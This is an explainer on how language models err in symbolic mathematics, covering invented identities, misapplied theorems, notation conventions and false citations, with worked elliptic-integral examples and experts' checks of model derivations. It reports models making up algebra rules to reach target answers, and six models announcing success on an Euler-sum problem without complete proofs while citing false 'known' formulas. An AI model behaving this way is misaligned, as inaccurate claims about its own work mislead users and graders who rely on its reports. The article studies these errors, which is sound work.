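# False identities and misapplied theorems in language models' symbolic mathematics

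## What does symbolic mathematics ask of a language model?

Symbolic mathematics is work with exact expressions, such as solving an equation for $x$, finding a formula for an integral, or simplifying a sum. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, does this work in writing. Each line should follow from the one before by algebra or by a known result, such as a formula from an integral table or a theorem that allows a limit and a sum to change places. The derivation goes wrong when the formula is false, or when the theorem is real but its conditions aren't met. The surrounding algebra can still be correct, which makes the error hard to see.

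### One integral, done two ways

Take the area under the curve $x/(1+x^2)$ between 0 and 1:

$$\int_0^1 \frac{x}{1+x^2}\,dx$$

A numerical method cuts the area into strips and adds them up. With four strips, each as tall as the curve at the strip's midpoint, the total is 0.3492, and with a hundred it is 0.346578. More strips give more correct digits, and the answer is always a decimal.

The symbolic method looks for the exact value. Put $u = 1+x^2$. Then $du = 2x\,dx$, so $x\,dx$ is half of $du$, and as $x$ runs from 0 to 1, $u$ runs from 1 to 2. The integral becomes

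$$\frac12\int_1^2 \frac{du}{u} = \frac12(\ln 2 - \ln 1) = \frac12 \ln 2 \approx 0.346574,$$

because the natural logarithm $\ln u$ has derivative $1/u$.

Both steps of the symbolic solution rely on theorems, which hold only under certain conditions, called hypotheses. The last step needs $1/u$ to be continuous from 1 to 2. It is, though people usually don't write that down for an easy integral. But applying the same method to $1/x^2$ between $-1$ and 1 without checking continuity gives $-2$, which must be wrong because the function is positive wherever it is defined. The theorem does not apply because $1/x^2$ goes to infinity at $x=0$, but the algebra doesn't show this.

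### Special functions, closed forms and identities

Many integrals cannot be written in terms of powers, exponentials, logarithms and trigonometric functions. Mathematicians named the integrals and sums of this kind that kept turning up, and catalogued their properties. These named functions are called special functions. The gamma function $\Gamma$, which extends the factorial beyond whole numbers ($\Gamma(5) = 4! = 24$), is probably the best known.

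Tang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *INTEGRALBENCH*, a test set of 317 graduate-level integrals, give an example that involves another one, the dilogarithm $\mathrm{Li}_2$:

$$\int_0^1 \frac{\ln\left(2x+\sqrt{1+4x^2}\right)}{\sqrt{1+4x^2}}\,\arccos x\,dx = -\frac{\pi}{16}\,\mathrm{Li}_2(-4) \approx 0.465336591$$

The integral comes from page 166 of Yury Brychkov's *Handbook of Special Functions*. The expression with $\mathrm{Li}_2$ is a closed form, meaning an exact expression built from an agreed list of functions and constants, with no integral or infinite sum left to work out. Someone who allows only the functions taught in school would say that this integral has not been solved, because $\mathrm{Li}_2$ is not on their list.

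The dilogarithm also shows how easily a condition gets lost. The usual way to introduce it is as the sum

$$\mathrm{Li}_2(z) = z + \frac{z^2}{4} + \frac{z^3}{9} + \frac{z^4}{16} + \cdots$$

For real $z$, this sum converges only when $z$ lies between $-1$ and 1. At $z=-4$, the value in the integral above, the terms grow without limit and the sum diverges. The function's value there comes from a second definition, $-\int_0^z \ln(1-t)/t\,dt$, which agrees with the sum wherever the sum converges and extends it beyond that range.

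An identity is an equation that holds for every value of its variables within a stated domain. Schools tend to teach the equation without the domain. Wolfram's *PowerExpand*, the manual page for a Mathematica command, gives a standard example, $\sqrt{xy} = \sqrt{x}\sqrt{y}$, which holds for positive real numbers but fails when $x=-2$ and $y=-3$. The left side is then $\sqrt6$, about 2.449, while the right side is $i\sqrt2 \cdot i\sqrt3 = -\sqrt6$, where $i$ is the square root of $-1$. Formulas for special functions often have several parameters, each with its own restrictions, so there are many more conditions to remember.

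### How a model writes a derivation

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Large Language Models for Mathematicians*, Frieder, Berner and colleagues (2023) illustrate how a model generates text using GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given the text "Prove that pi", the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next, and "is" gets the highest probability. A sampling rule then picks one token; the simplest rule picks the most probable. The program adds that token to the text and repeats the computation on the longer text, thousands of times for a derivation of a few pages.

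Training sets these probabilities by comparing the model's predictions with the token that actually came next in existing text, then adjusting the model's billions of parameters to shrink the gap. A model learns a great deal of mathematics this way, but it does not gain a copy of Brychkov's handbook that it can consult. When it "recalls" a formula for $\Gamma$ or $\mathrm{Li}_2$, it writes the formula token by token, like everything else, and it states a version with a wrong sign or a missing condition just as confidently as the correct one.

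Newer models write long working before they answer. Since every new token depends on all the text so far, a model can try a formula at $x=1$, find a mismatch in its working, and start again, though this helps only when it makes the check.

The other development is software that lets a model search the web or run programs. A program's output is added to the text, and the model continues from there, so a decimal value can come from arithmetic instead of prediction. But the model still chooses what to compute. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, studied this in engineering simulation code, which is related to symbolic mathematics but not the same. They analysed 249 runs in which a model could execute and revise its code but still submitted a wrong program. In 28.5% of these runs, the model's own tests contained the same error as the program.

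### Two kinds of software that do not guess

A computer algebra system (CAS), such as Mathematica or the free Python library SymPy, manipulates formulas using rules that programmers wrote in advance. In SymPy's tutorial *Simplification*, for example, the software turns $\sin^2 x + \cos^2 x$ into 1 and $\Gamma(x)/\Gamma(x-2)$ into $(x-2)(x-1)$.

The rules can still apply too broadly. Up to version 0.6.5, SymPy automatically replaced $\sqrt{xy}$ with $\sqrt{x}\sqrt{y}$, whatever $x$ and $y$ were. SymPy's *Automatic Simplification* gives the counterexample $x=y=-1$, where the first expression is 1 and the second is $-1$. Since version 0.6.6, SymPy has made the replacement only if the user has declared both variables nonnegative. So a CAS can misuse an identity, as a language model can, but the CAS's rule is in its source code, where someone can find it and fix it permanently.

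A proof assistant, by contrast, checks arguments. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that in practice a computer has to do it. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) calls Lean the most popular proof-assistant language among mathematicians. Lean's shared library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions by Hales's count.

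Mathlib's version of the square-root rule for real numbers takes a proof that $x \geq 0$ as one of its inputs, and the step fails without it. In ordinary mathematical writing, and in a language model's output, the author can use the rule without proving this hypothesis.

The drawback of formal proofs is their length. A formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic announced in September 2026 runs to 13 million lines, though AI wrote them in 11 days. Models and proof assistants therefore work well together, and *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) describes the usual division of labour, in which AI explores and conjectures and Lean verifies. Most people who ask a chatbot for an integral get an answer that no proof assistant has verified.

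### Scoring a model's mathematics

Researchers measure mathematical ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule. A final-answer benchmark scores only the last line of a solution. Tang and colleagues, for example, count a numerical answer as correct if it lies within $10^{-6}$ of the true value. This method is easy and objective, but it gives full marks to a bad derivation that reaches the right answer. For example, cancelling the sixes in $\frac{16}{64}$ gives the correct answer, $\frac14$, even though cancelling digits is not a valid rule.

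In a proof-graded benchmark, people or other models judge the whole argument. First Proof, for example, sets research-level questions whose answers experts have found but not yet published. Boldt (2026) summarises its second batch, from June 2026, in *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations*. Four AI systems each tried ten problems, and several independent experts judged every solution without knowing which system had written it. Seven of the ten problems received at least one acceptable solution, but no single system necessarily solved all seven.

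The same issue comes up with a single model, because sampling makes its answers vary from run to run. Three scores deal with this:

- pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is correct.
- pass@3 is the chance that at least one of three attempts is correct.
- all@3 is the chance that all three are correct. Some papers, *Don't Pass@k* (2025) among them, use the notation pass^k for the general version with k attempts.

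Suppose a model tries one problem five times and gets it right three times. Then pass@1 is 60%. There are ten ways to choose three of the five attempts. Only two attempts failed, so every choice of three contains a success, and pass@3 is 100%. Just one of the ten choices consists of the three successes, so all@3 is 10%. In general, with $c$ correct attempts out of $n$,

$$\text{pass@3} = 1 - \binom{n-c}{3}\Big/\binom{n}{3}, \qquad \text{all@3} = \binom{c}{3}\Big/\binom{n}{3}.$$

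| Correct attempts out of 5 | pass@1 | pass@3 | all@3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 60% | 0% |
| 2 | 40% | 90% | 0% |
| 3 | 60% | 100% | 10% |
| 4 | 80% | 100% | 40% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The gap between pass@3 and all@3 persists in strong models. In tests by Hamdi and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 96.5% on pass@3 and 77.1% on all@3 when it could run and revise its code, compared with 90.6% and 65.9% when it could not. They also point out that pass@3 does not measure whether the model can tell which of its attempts is correct. Users without the answer key often can't tell which attempt is correct.

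### Where models stand in December 2026

Language models have now solved famous open problems, and many of the proofs have computer-checked versions. In July 2026 a model proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in graph theory, and Boldt notes that the proof came with a Lean version. In October OpenAI released a large batch of results from an internal model, announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. In November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of the zeta function. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies it as correct.

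A system's peak ability can be far higher than its everyday reliability, so it is a poor guide to how far to trust an ordinary derivation that nobody has checked. Suppose a system proves a certain theorem once in a thousand attempts. If it makes 3,000 independent attempts and a proof assistant rejects the failures, it will find a correct proof about 95% of the time. With a single attempt and no checker, it will be wrong 99.9% of the time. Longer derivations are also less reliable. If each step is right with probability 0.99 and errors are independent, a 50-step derivation is free of error only about 61% of the time. Real errors are surely not independent, so this is only a rough guide to the size of the effect.

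*How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) calls AI "remarkably good at proving theorems", with or without a proof assistant. But Boldt, writing in August 2026, says that proofs by language models commonly contain subtle mistakes, some of them fatal.

The October release has a bit of evidence for each. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, the release contained 722 papers, around 45% of them with some Lean code. By mid-November OpenAI had retracted three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error. The true number of bad papers among the roughly 400 without Lean code could be a good deal higher, since three is only how many people had caught in the first five or six weeks. If experts had checked all of them line by line, three would be an excellent record.

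## In what ways can a cited identity or theorem be wrong?

A model can copy a false formula, ignore a theorem's conditions, misread the symbols in a true formula, or cite a reference that doesn't exist. These errors need different fixes, so it helps to name them separately. Numerical examples with the complete elliptic integrals $K$ and $E$ can illustrate most of them. There seems to be no published case of a language model asserting a false product formula for these functions, so the false elliptic formulas below are made up for illustration, except where a named source printed them.

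### The functions K and E

The school formula for the period of a pendulum, $2\pi\sqrt{L/g}$, is accurate only for small swings. If you release a pendulum of length $L$ at an angle $\theta$ from the vertical, the exact period is $4\sqrt{L/g}\;K(k)$, where $k = \sin(\theta/2)$ and

$$K(k)=\int_0^{\pi/2}\left(1-k^2\sin^2 t\right)^{-1/2}dt.$$

Its companion is

$$E(k)=\int_0^{\pi/2}\left(1-k^2\sin^2 t\right)^{1/2}dt,$$

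which gives the perimeter of an ellipse. The number $k$, between 0 and 1, is the modulus. At $k=0$ both integrals equal $\pi/2$, about 1.5708. As $k$ approaches 1, $K$ grows without limit and $E$ falls to 1.

For a pendulum released at 60 degrees, $k = 1/2$ and $K(k) = 1.6858$, so the period is 7% longer than the small-angle formula predicts. At 90 degrees, $k = 1/\sqrt2$ and $K(k) = 1.8541$, so the period is 18% longer.

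Formulas for $K$ and $E$ often involve the complementary modulus $k' = \sqrt{1-k^2}$. Mathematicians write $K'$ for $K(k')$ and $E'$ for $E(k')$; the prime does not mean a derivative here. If $k=1/2$, then $k' = \sqrt3/2 \approx 0.8660$. The two moduli are equal only at $k = 1/\sqrt2$.

Anyone with a calculator can check values of $K$ using the arithmetic-geometric mean (AGM). To find the AGM of two positive numbers, we replace them with their average and the square root of their product, and repeat until the two agree. The formula is $K(k) = \pi/(2\,\mathrm{AGM}(1,k'))$, which holds for $k^2<1$ according to MaRDI, an online database of formulas. For $k=1/2$, the pair 1 and 0.866025 becomes 0.933013 and 0.930605, then 0.931809 and 0.931808. Dividing $\pi/2$ by 0.931808 gives 1.68575.

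### An invented identity beside a true one

Suppose a derivation contains the line "by the well-known product formula for complete elliptic integrals, $K(k)K(k') = \pi^2/4$". It looks respectable, and $\pi^2/4$ does turn up in this subject. Campbell, Glasser and Zhou (2024), in *Multiple Elliptic Integrals and Differential Equations*, prove that

$$\int_0^1 K\!\left(2\sqrt{x(1-x)}\right)dx = \frac{\pi^2}{4}.$$

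But the product formula is false. At $k=1/\sqrt2$ the left side is $1.8541^2 = 3.4376$ and the right side is 2.4674. The formula also fails for every other modulus with $0<k<1$, because the integrand of $K$ is greater than 1 except at $t=0$, so both $K$ and $K'$ exceed $\pi/2$ and their product exceeds $\pi^2/4$.

This is an invented identity, a false formula that a model presents as known. Using it to find $K(\sqrt3/2)$ from $K(1/2)$ means dividing 2.4674 by 1.6858, which gives 1.4637 instead of the correct 2.1565. For a pendulum released at 120 degrees, the resulting period is 7% shorter than the small-angle formula gives, while the true period is 37% longer.

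The true relation between these four quantities is due to Legendre:

$$EK' + E'K - KK' = \frac{\pi}{2}, \qquad 0<k<1.$$

*Analytical Evaluation of Signature 2 Ramanujan-Type Series via Elementary Transformations* (Fernández Refolio, 2026) states it with this range. The range excludes the endpoints because the left side is undefined there. At $k=0$, for example, $K'$ is infinite, so the left side contains infinity minus infinity.

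At $k=1/\sqrt2$, $K'=K$ and $E'=E$, so the left side becomes $K(2E-K)$. With $K = 1.854075$ and $E=1.350644$, this is $1.854075 \times 0.847213 = 1.570796$, which agrees with $\pi/2$ to every digit shown. The agreement is exact. Fungrim, an online collection of formulas for special functions, lists closed forms for $K$ and $E$ at this point, and they satisfy $E = K/2 + \pi/(4K)$. Substituting this into $K(2E-K)$ gives $\pi/2$.

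Of course, one point doesn't prove an identity. Here are the same quantities at several moduli:

| $k$ | $K$ | $K'$ | $KK'$ | $EK'+E'K-KK'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5747 | 3.6956 | 5.8197 | 1.5708 |
| 1/2 | 1.6858 | 2.1565 | 3.6353 | 1.5708 |
| $1/\sqrt2$ | 1.8541 | 1.8541 | 3.4376 | 1.5708 |
| $\sqrt3/2$ | 2.1565 | 1.6858 | 3.6353 | 1.5708 |

The product $KK'$ changes from row to row, so the table rules out any formula that sets $KK'$ equal to a constant, though it doesn't prove Legendre's relation.

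### A formula that passes at one point

Now consider a better false formula:

$$K(k)K(k') = \frac{\Gamma(1/4)^4}{16\pi}.$$

The right side is 3.4376, so a check at $k=1/\sqrt2$ succeeds to any number of digits. At $k=1/2$ the left side is 3.6353, so the formula is off by a little less than 6%.

The formula is correct at $k = 1/\sqrt2$ but is stated for general $k$. *The integrals in Gradshteyn and Ryzhik. Part 16* (Boettner and Moll, 2010) derives $K(1/\sqrt2) = \Gamma(1/4)^2/(4\sqrt\pi)$, which is also entry 8.129.1 in Gradshteyn and Ryzhik's table of integrals. Since $K' = K$ at this modulus, squaring that value gives the product $KK'$.

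$1/\sqrt2$ is also the most tempting value of $k$ at which to test a formula about $K$ and $K'$, because their exact values there are easy to look up. Testing a second special value would have revealed the problem. At $k\approx0.2588$, where $K'/K = \sqrt3$, Fungrim's closed form for $K$ contains $\Gamma(1/3)$ instead of $\Gamma(1/4)$, and the product $KK'$ is 4.4238.

The name for this error depends on how the derivation uses the formula. If it gives the formula for every $k$, the formula is false, so it is an invented identity. If it correctly gives the special value, whose only hypothesis is $k=1/\sqrt2$, but then uses it in a problem where $k=1/2$, the error is a misapplied result. A misapplied result is a true identity or theorem used where its hypotheses fail or where nobody has checked them.

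A real example of the same trap comes from ordinary software. MathLive's *Elliptic integrals* is a reference page that a script generates from Fungrim's formulas. One of them expresses the AGM of $a$ and $b$ through $K$:

$$\mathrm{AGM}(a,b) = \frac{\pi(a+b)}{4K(k)}, \qquad k^2 = \left(\frac{a-b}{a+b}\right)^2.$$

The page omits a pair of parentheses, printing $k^2$ as $(a-b)/(a+b)^2$ instead of $((a-b)/(a+b))^2$. The two expressions agree whenever $a-b=1$, so the printed version gives the correct answer, 1.4568, at $a=2$, $b=1$. At $a=3$, $b=1$ it gives 1.9349, but the AGM is 1.8636. The conditions on $a$ and $b$ printed beside the formula are correct, so reading them more carefully would not reveal the error.

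### A true formula outside its range

Clausen's formula is a genuine result about the square of $K$. It uses the series

$$S(x) = \sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\left[\frac{1}{4^n}\binom{2n}{n}\right]^3x^n = 1 + \frac{x}{8} + \frac{27x^2}{512} + \cdots,$$

which specialists write as the hypergeometric function ${}_3F_2(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12;1,1;x)$. The formula says that

$$\left(\frac{2K(k)}{\pi}\right)^2 = S(4k^2k'^2), \qquad 0 < k \le \frac{1}{\sqrt2}.$$

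Fernández Refolio gives this range. *Elliptic integral evaluations of Bessel moments* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2008) gives the same range in different notation, with $k=\sin(\alpha/2)$ and $\alpha$ from 0 to $\pi/2$.

At $k=1/2$ both sides equal 1.1517. At $k=\sqrt3/2$, which is outside the range, the left side is 1.8848 but the right side is still 1.1517. Swapping $k$ and $k'$ leaves $4k^2k'^2$ unchanged (it is $3/4$ for this pair), so the series has the same value at both moduli, but $K$ is larger at the larger modulus. Above $1/\sqrt2$ the series equals $(2K'/\pi)^2$ instead.

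Nothing in the calculation reveals this error, because the series converges and gives a positive number of about the right size. For the pendulum released at 120 degrees, the misapplied formula gives a period 7% longer than the school formula does, which a physicist might well accept, but the correct period is 37% longer.

A close relative of Clausen's formula fails much more visibly. Fernández Refolio rewrites it as

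$$K(k)^2 = \frac{\pi^2}{4(1-k^2)}\,S\!\left(-\frac{4k^2}{(1-k^2)^2}\right),$$

which holds for $0<k\le\sqrt2-1$, or about 0.4142. Beyond that limit the terms of the series grow, so at $k=1/2$ there is no sum to compute. Anyone who tries to get a number out of it will notice, though a purely symbolic derivation could carry the series along for pages.

It is easy to see how the range of Clausen's formula gets lost, because it isn't in the general theorem that carries Clausen's name. As specialfunctionswiki's page on Clausen's formula states it, the theorem writes the square of one hypergeometric function as another. One special case is

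$${}_2F_1\!\left(\tfrac14,\tfrac14;1;x\right)^2 = S(x).$$

To bring in $K$, you need a second identity, ${}_2F_1(\tfrac14,\tfrac14;1;4k^2k'^2) = 2K(k)/\pi$, which holds only up to $k^2 = 1/2$, so combining the two results introduces this restriction. The wiki page also notes that *Higher Transcendental Functions*, a standard handbook from 1953, printed Clausen's general formula incorrectly and fixed it in the errata, so copying from the handbook would not have been safe either.

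Some formulas hold only over a limited range, and a different formula applies outside it. Campbell and colleagues evaluate an integral with a parameter $a$, and their closed form is valid for $0\le a\le1$. They give a different expression for $a\ge1$ and note that the integral has no smooth continuation across $a=1$. At $a=2$ the first closed form gives 1.9258, but the integral equals 1.1987.

### One symbol, two functions

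The value of $K(0.5)$ depends on how $K$ is defined. If 0.5 is the modulus $k$, the value is 1.6858. But many books and programs define $K$ as a function of the parameter $m=k^2$, so 0.5 corresponds to the modulus $1/\sqrt2$ and the value is 1.8541.

Fungrim uses $m$, as does Mathematica, whose command appears in Wolfram Research's *EllipticK*. The GNU Scientific Library, a free collection of numerical routines, uses $k$, and its manual page *Legendre Form of Complete Elliptic Integrals* warns that the handbook by Abramowitz and Stegun uses $m$. For the pendulum released at 60 degrees, typing $k=0.5$ into a program that takes $m$ gives a period 18% longer than the school formula does, instead of the correct 7%. In *Problem with elliptic integrals*, a thread on the forum of the programming language Julia, a reply traces a user's puzzling result to this mix-up.

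The word "modulus" doesn't identify the convention either, because Boettner and Moll define $K(k)$ in the usual way and then call $k^2$ the modulus. The complete elliptic integral of the third kind, $\Pi$, has an extra argument $n$. Boettner and Moll put $n^2$ in the integrand where Fungrim puts $n$, so $\Pi(1/2,0)$ is 1.8138 in Boettner and Moll's notation and 2.2214 in Fungrim's.

Mixed conventions can also make a true identity look false. Suppose a test of Legendre's relation at $k=0.5$, where $k'=0.8660$, passes those two numbers to functions that expect $m$. The left side comes out as 0.869 instead of 1.571, because the test has used $\sqrt{1-k^2}$ while the complement of $m$ is $1-m$, as Wolfram Research writes it. So a numerical mismatch shows that something is wrong, but the error may be in the test.

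A convention error counts as a misapplied result, since a formula is true only under the definitions its source uses. It is probably the easiest of these errors to repair once someone notices it, because usually you only have to square an argument or take its square root.

### A theorem with an unchecked hypothesis

So far the borrowed results have been formulas. A derivation can also borrow permission to do something, such as swapping the order of two operations. One popular theorem of this kind allows differentiation under the integral sign:

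$$\frac{d}{da}\int f(x,a)\,dx = \int \frac{\partial f}{\partial a}(x,a)\,dx.$$

To find how an integral changes with $a$, you may differentiate the function inside it with respect to $a$. Conrad's *Differentiating Under the Integral Sign* collects many cases where this works. For example, $\int_0^\infty e^{-ax}\,dx = 1/a$ for positive $a$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $a$ and changing the signs gives $\int_0^\infty xe^{-ax}\,dx = 1/a^2$, with no further integration.

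Now try it on

$$\int_0^\infty\frac{\sin(ax)}{x}\,dx = \frac{\pi}{2},$$

which holds for every $a>0$. The right side does not depend on $a$, so its derivative is 0. On the left, the derivative of $\sin(ax)/x$ with respect to $a$ is $\cos(ax)$. The theorem seems to say that

$$0 = \int_0^\infty\cos(ax)\,dx.$$

But this integral has no value, because up to a cutoff $T$ it equals $\sin(aT)/a$, which keeps oscillating between $-1/a$ and $1/a$ as $T$ grows. The starting formula and the derivative of $\sin(ax)/x$ were both correct, but moving the derivative inside the integral was not valid.

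*Evaluation of integrals by differentiation with respect to a parameter* (2019) gives sufficient conditions for differentiating under the integral sign when the integral runs from 0 to infinity. The function and its derivative in $a$ must be continuous, the original integral must converge, and the differentiated integral must converge uniformly over the range of $a$. Uniform convergence means that for any tolerance, one cutoff makes the remaining tail smaller than that tolerance for every $a$ in the range. The cosine integral doesn't converge for any value of $a$, so the theorem does not apply.

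Someone can spot this failure and still blame the wrong hypothesis. The wiki of Brilliant, a maths-teaching site, uses the same example as a warning but wrongly attributes the failure to $\sin(ax)/x$ not being continuously differentiable at $x=0$. The derivative in $a$ is $\cos(ax)$, which is continuous everywhere, including at $x=0$. The failure comes from the behaviour as $x$ goes to infinity.

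Conrad shows a legitimate way to use the method here. Put a damping factor into the integral and let the parameter control the damping:

$$F(t) = \int_0^\infty e^{-tx}\,\frac{\sin x}{x}\,dx, \qquad t>0.$$

Differentiating inside now gives $-\int_0^\infty e^{-tx}\sin x\,dx = -1/(1+t^2)$. The decay of $e^{-tx}$ makes this integral converge, uniformly for $t$ above any fixed positive number. Since $F(t)$ goes to 0 as $t$ goes to infinity, $F(t) = \pi/2-\arctan t$. Letting $t$ go to 0 suggests, correctly, that the undamped integral is $\pi/2$. But Conrad calls this step delicate and justifies it separately, because the integral of $\sin x/x$ converges only through cancellation between its positive and negative parts. A derivation that differentiated correctly and then just set $t=0$ would reach the right answer without justifying that step.

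Very good mathematicians have made this mistake. Talvila (2000), in *Some divergent trigonometric integrals*, traces one instance to Augustin-Louis Cauchy, who in 1815 and again in 1825 correctly evaluated

$$\int_0^\infty \sin(x^2)\cos(bx)\,dx$$

and then differentiated inside the integral with respect to $b$. The result was a formula for $\int_0^\infty x\sin(x^2)\sin(bx)\,dx$, which diverges. David Bierens de Haan copied the value into his tables in 1858, and Gradshteyn and Ryzhik's table has included it since 1963. Talvila counts 185 years of copying. Mathematica 4.0 returned the same wrong value, though its competitor Maple correctly reported that the integral diverges.

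At $b=1$ the formula gives 0.3811. Integration by parts shows where that number comes from. For large $T$, the integral from 0 to $T$ is close to

$$0.3811 - \tfrac12\cos(T^2)\sin T,$$

so it keeps swinging by up to a half on either side of the printed value. The tables had recorded the centre of an oscillation as if it were a limit. This may be partly why the entry survived so long, since a rough numerical check with an unlucky cutoff could land quite close to it.

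### Missing support and false references

An unsupported claim is a non-trivial statement, true or false, that a derivation needs but states without a proof or a source. An example is "it is standard that $KK'$ is smallest at $k=1/\sqrt2$". This is true and consistent with the table above, but four rows of numbers don't prove it, and the proof takes some work. If the sentence said $k=1/2$ instead, it would be false but sound just as convincing. Words such as "standard" and "well known" often mark unsupported claims.

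Whether an identity is non-trivial depends on the reader. Nobody wants a citation for $\sin^2x+\cos^2x=1$, and an expert on elliptic integrals might feel the same about Legendre's relation. Two careful graders who should agree on whether $KK'=\pi^2/4$ holds can therefore still disagree about whether a line is an unsupported claim.

A fabricated citation is a reference to a work or numbered theorem that does not exist, or to a real work that does not contain the stated result. Citing "Gradshteyn and Ryzhik, entry 8.129.1" for $KK'=\pi^2/4$ would be a fabricated citation, because that entry gives the value of $K(1/\sqrt2)$. Citing the same entry for Legendre's relation would be another, even though the relation is true. A model can also accurately cite a real entry whose formula is false, as when it quotes Cauchy's divergent integral from Gradshteyn and Ryzhik. Checking either a formula or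 its reference therefore gives little evidence about the other.

*FG-PRM* (2024), a scheme for detecting errors in models' mathematical reasoning, classifies them differently. Its fabrication category covers facts that no outside source can verify, so it would include both a nonexistent theorem and a nonexistent institute. The distinction between formulas and references is more useful here, because correcting a reference won't repair a false formula.

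All of this differs from an algebra slip, where the borrowed result is right and the model mishandles it. At $k=1/\sqrt2$, Legendre's relation says $2EK-K^2=\pi/2$. Solving for $E$ gives

$$E = \frac K2+\frac{\pi}{4K} = 1.3506.$$

Forgetting to halve the second term gives $K/2+\pi/(2K)\approx 1.7743$, which can't be right because $E$ is never larger than $\pi/2$. Anyone who redoes that line will find the mistake, even without knowing anything about elliptic integrals. But redoing the algebra after an invented identity won't reveal the error, because each later line follows from the one before.

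The boundary between a slip and a false rule is sometimes unclear. *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, made up rules of algebra to reach target results, and a grader who saw only the faulty line might have called it a slip. The line's justification helps to tell the two apart. If the line is presented only as a rearrangement of earlier expressions, a mistake in it is a slip. If it relies on a rule or theorem from elsewhere, a grader has to check whether that result exists, what its symbols mean and whether its conditions hold.

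## What have experts found when they checked derivations line by line?

Few people publish line-by-line checks, since it is slow work to follow a long derivation that may turn out to be worthless. The most detailed one for special functions comes from David Bailey of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. In February 2026 he gave six models a problem from research he had recently finished with two colleagues. *Experience using AI software to prove Euler sum results* (Bailey, 2026) prints the key lines of each answer and explains where they go wrong.

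### Three problems about harmonic numbers

An Euler sum is an infinite series containing harmonic numbers $H_k = 1+\frac12+\cdots+\frac1k$. Many Euler sums have short closed forms. For example, $\sum H_k/k^2 = 2\zeta(3)$, where $\zeta(3) = 1+\frac18+\frac1{27}+\cdots \approx 1.2021$.

Bailey's closed forms use the digamma function $\psi$, which is the derivative of $\ln\Gamma$, and its own derivatives $\psi'$, $\psi''$ and so on, the polygamma functions. (Unlike the prime in $K'$, these primes do mean derivatives.) Problem 1 asks for a proof that, for any $t$ that isn't an integer and any integer $p\ge2$,

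$$\sum_{k=1}^\infty \frac{H_k}{(k+t)^p} = \frac{p!\,t^{-p-1} + (-1)^p\big(R_p(t) + 2(\gamma+\psi(t))\,\psi^{(p-1)}(t) - \psi^{(p)}(1+t)\big)}{2\,(p-1)!}.$$

Here $\gamma\approx0.5772$ is Euler's constant, $\psi^{(p)}$ is the $p$-th derivative of $\psi$, and $R_p(t)$ is shorthand for a sum of products of derivatives,

$$R_p(t) = \sum_{j=1}^{p-2}\binom{p-1}{j}\,\psi^{(j)}(t)\,\psi^{(p-1-j)}(t),$$

which has no terms, and so equals 0, when $p=2$.

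Problem 2 has $mk+n$ in place of $k+t$, for positive whole numbers $m$ and $n$ with no common factor. It is Problem 1 with $t=n/m$, divided by $m^p$. Problem 3 is the single case $m=5$, $n=1$, $p=2$:

$$\sum_{k=1}^\infty \frac{H_k}{(5k+1)^2} = \frac{1}{50}\Big(250+2\gamma\psi'(\tfrac15)+2\psi(\tfrac15)\psi'(\tfrac15)-\psi''(\tfrac65)\Big) \approx 0.0789.$$

Bailey considers these problems suitable for a good student working on part of a larger project. He reports results for all six models on Problem 3, one model on Problem 1, and none on Problem 2.

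| Model | Access in February 2026 | Trouble on Problem 3 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI's site, 10 February | Algebra error, then a false "known identity" |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek's site, 10 February | Divergent integral, then a false "known formula" |
| Gemini | Google's site, 17 February | False "known powerful identity" |
| GPT-5.1 | Third-party site, 17 February | Divergent sums and sign errors |
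| Gemini 3 Pro | Third-party site, 23 February | True "general identity" with no proof or source |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Third-party site, 25 February | False expansion, with the decisive steps missing |

All six finished by announcing success, and none had given a complete proof.

### Three false "known" formulas

DeepSeek's formula is a good one to work through. It said that

$$\sum_{k=1}^\infty\frac{H_k}{(k+a)^2} = \frac1a\Big[\psi(a+1)\psi'(a)-\tfrac12\psi''(a+1)\Big]+\frac{\psi'(a)-1/a}{a^2}+\frac{\gamma\psi'(a)}{a}+\frac{\psi(a+1)}{a^2}.$$

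Bailey tested it at $a=1/2$, where the sum is $7\zeta(3)-\pi^2\ln2 = 1.5733$. The right side needs three values: $\psi'(1/2)=4.93480$, $\psi(3/2)=0.03649$ and $\psi''(3/2)=-0.82880$. Its four parts are then

- $2\,(0.03649\times4.93480+0.41440) = 1.1889$
- $(4.93480-2)/0.25 = 11.7392$
- $2\times0.57722\times4.93480 = 5.6969$
- $0.03649/0.25 = 0.1460$

which add up to 18.7710, about 12 times the true value. You don't need to know the exact value to see the problem. The series begins $0.444+0.240+0.150+\cdots$ and has reached only 1.565 after a thousand terms.

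Gemini's "known powerful identity" for the same sum was

$$\tfrac12\Big[\psi''(a+1)+2\gamma\psi'(a+1)+2\psi(a+1)\psi'(a+1)\Big]+\cdots$$

Bailey says that no such identity exists. He gives no number for this one, but at $a=1/2$ the printed terms come to 0.1593, which is less than the first term of the series. A true formula does look quite similar:

$$\tfrac12\Big[-\psi''(a+1)+2\gamma\psi'(a+1)+2\psi(a+1)\psi'(a+1)\Big]+\frac{\gamma+\psi(a+1)}{a^2}-\frac{\psi'(a+1)}{a}.$$

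So Gemini had one sign wrong and dots where two more terms should have been.

ChatGPT's invented identity concerned a slightly different sum:

$$\sum_{n=0}^\infty\frac{\psi(n+b)}{(n+a)^2} = \psi(a)\psi'(a)-\tfrac12\psi''(a+b-a).$$

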